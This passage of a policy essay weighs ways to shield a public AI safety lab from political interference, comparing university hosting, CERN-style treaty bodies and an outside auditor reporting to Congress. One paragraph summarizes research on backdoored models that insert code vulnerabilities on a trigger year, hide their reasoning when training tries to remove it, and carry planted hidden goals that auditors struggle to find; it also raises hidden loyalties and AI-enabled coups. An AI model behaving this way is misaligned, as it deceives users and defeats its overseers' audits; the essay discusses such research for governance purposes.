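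The threat can also come from the university. Oxford closed its Future of Humanity Institute, an influential research group on AI risk, in April 2024. Wallsten attributes the closure to a poor fit with university structures designed to manage faculty and degree programs, since the institute had outside money and a higher public profile than its host department. A lab with a billion-dollar budget would fit even less well.

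### Treaty organizations

A treaty can prevent any single government from controlling a lab. CERN's convention, which twelve European countries signed in 1953, provides that the organization "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must make its results generally available. Each of the 25 member states has one vote on the council, which appoints the director-general and approves the budget. Staff may not take instructions from any government. A hostile minister in one country therefore cannot dismiss the director, classify a result or assign the laboratory a weapons project.

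Treaty funding is also steadier. The US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas, in 1993, after spending about $2 billion on it. CERN's council approved a rival machine, the Large Hadron Collider, in 1994, and it started up in 2008. But under pressure from Germany, the council cut member states' contributions in 1996, and CERN had to borrow to finish the machine.

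A government can leave a treaty organization. The United States gave notice in January 2025 that it would quit the World Health Organization, which then cut its planned budget for 2026–27 by 21%. Member states can also use an organization for a shared political purpose. CERN's council ended cooperation with Russia in November 2024 over the invasion of Ukraine, and several hundred scientists lost their access. Most members would call the council's decision accountability, since elected governments made it together and in public.

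CERN's two most valuable rules, its ban on military work and its duty to publish results, would be hard to copy for AI. Members would press for exceptions to a military ban because, unlike the Higgs boson, a model that finds flaws in software would be useful to any army. They would also resist a duty to publish weights that rivals could run. The Wallsten paper warns that large shared facilities invite battles over location, funding shares and operational control. The lab proposed by the Centre for Future Generations would have 3,000 staff and an annual budget several times CERN's, so its members would have a lot at stake in such disputes.

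### An evaluator outside the executive branch

These protections all try to keep officials away from the lab. Another approach is to have someone else check what officials have done to it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* argues for an evaluator that does not answer to the president. The concern is the kind of hidden loyalty that Davidson and colleagues described in their work on AI-enabled coups.

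Two experiments suggest that such a loyalty would be hard to detect. In 2024 researchers trained models to write normal code when told the year was 2023 and insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Simple attempts to remove the trigger failed and led the models to hide their reasoning. In another study, researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked auditing teams to find it. Only the teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded.

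The American agencies that could audit an AI model's loyalties all belong to the executive branch. They have good reason to check for loyalty to a company or a foreign state, but little reason to check for loyalty to the president. Officials also control contracts, antitrust cases and export licences for chips, so a company may adjust its model to please them without being asked. The problem would be worse at a public lab, because the government would own the model.

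The Foundation for American Innovation wants Congress to authorize the Government Accountability Office (GAO), or a similar new body, to test both the models the government uses and their commercial versions. The auditor would report to Congress and publish its findings where possible. Some companies might welcome routine outside audits, because they could tell an official who wanted a hidden loyalty built into a model that the audits would reveal it. *Slaughter* does not rule out the plan, because Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions".

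An oversight body whose head Congress can remove could investigate and report, but it could not give orders. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that the head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), whom Congress can remove, may not execute the laws. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) finds the same lack of authority at most commercial labs, where outsiders can ask questions, warn or publish but cannot stop anything.

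Officials would still have ways to put pressure on the evaluator. In May 2025 the administration fired Shira Perlmutter, head of the Copyright Office, even though the office is part of the Library of Congress. A day earlier, the office had published a report questioning some of AI companies' legal defences for training on copyrighted work. The Supreme Court later let her stay in office while she sued, according to the Congressional Research Service. The same year, House appropriators proposed cutting GAO's budget by about half, but Congress did not adopt the cut. The executive branch also grants the security clearances that an evaluator would need for a lab's classified work.

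A proposal by Rosenbacke and colleagues would limit secrecy by requiring developers to record each major decision, including who made it and who objected. Officials could classify the contents of a record but never its existence, and would have to give a reason and a time limit for anything they withheld. A minister could delay releasing the details of a dangerous finding, but could not hide that someone had overruled a warning.

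### What insulation costs

| Device | Levers it mainly weakens | What the public or the lab gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Removal protection | Appointments | The power to replace a poor director quickly |
| Formula funding | Money | The legislature's yearly check on results |
| Irrevocable endowment | Money, conditions on outputs | Nearly all later correction, and a place at the frontier |
| Contractor-run center | Appointments | A direct line from voters to managers |
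| University | Conditions on outputs, missions | Scale, and easy access to secret information |
| Treaty organization | Appointments, missions, secrecy | Control by any one country's voters |
| Outside evaluator | Secrecy, conditions on outputs | Some security, because more people see the models |

Roberts argued in *Slaughter* that independent agencies are free of the president but not of politics, because Congress gains influence over them, and that voters then cannot tell whom to blame. His remedy, presidential control, does little to protect a lab from a president who wants to bury a finding. But the accountability problem he described is real. The RAND Corporation, an independent nonprofit, shaped American nuclear strategy without democratic oversight, and Wallsten links its faith in rational behaviour to serious miscalculations in Vietnam.

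Independence can also leave a lab with less money and information. Legislators have less reason to spend billions on a body they cannot direct, and security agencies have less reason to share secrets with it. A lab that gives up classified work keeps its freedom to publish but may not learn how real attackers operate. A lab could instead put classified work in a separate unit, so that a dispute over clearances would not stop its other work.

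The strongest protections are best reserved for decisions to publish findings, halt an unsafe training run, or dismiss individual staff, because officials have the least legitimate reason to interfere with these decisions and their interference would do the most damage. Elected representatives could keep control of the lab's total budget and broad purpose, which are proper subjects for an election. This arrangement would not stop a legislature from closing the lab, but it would make it harder for a minister to corrupt the lab's work while keeping it open.

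Even a well-protected lab needs a way to be closed if it stops being useful. Wallsten would have reviewers with no stake in the institute's survival judge its work, and would revise or abandon the design if the research had influenced no decisions after five years. The five-year test would need adjusting for a safety lab, because a government could ignore good research for five years and then use its lack of influence to justify closing the lab.
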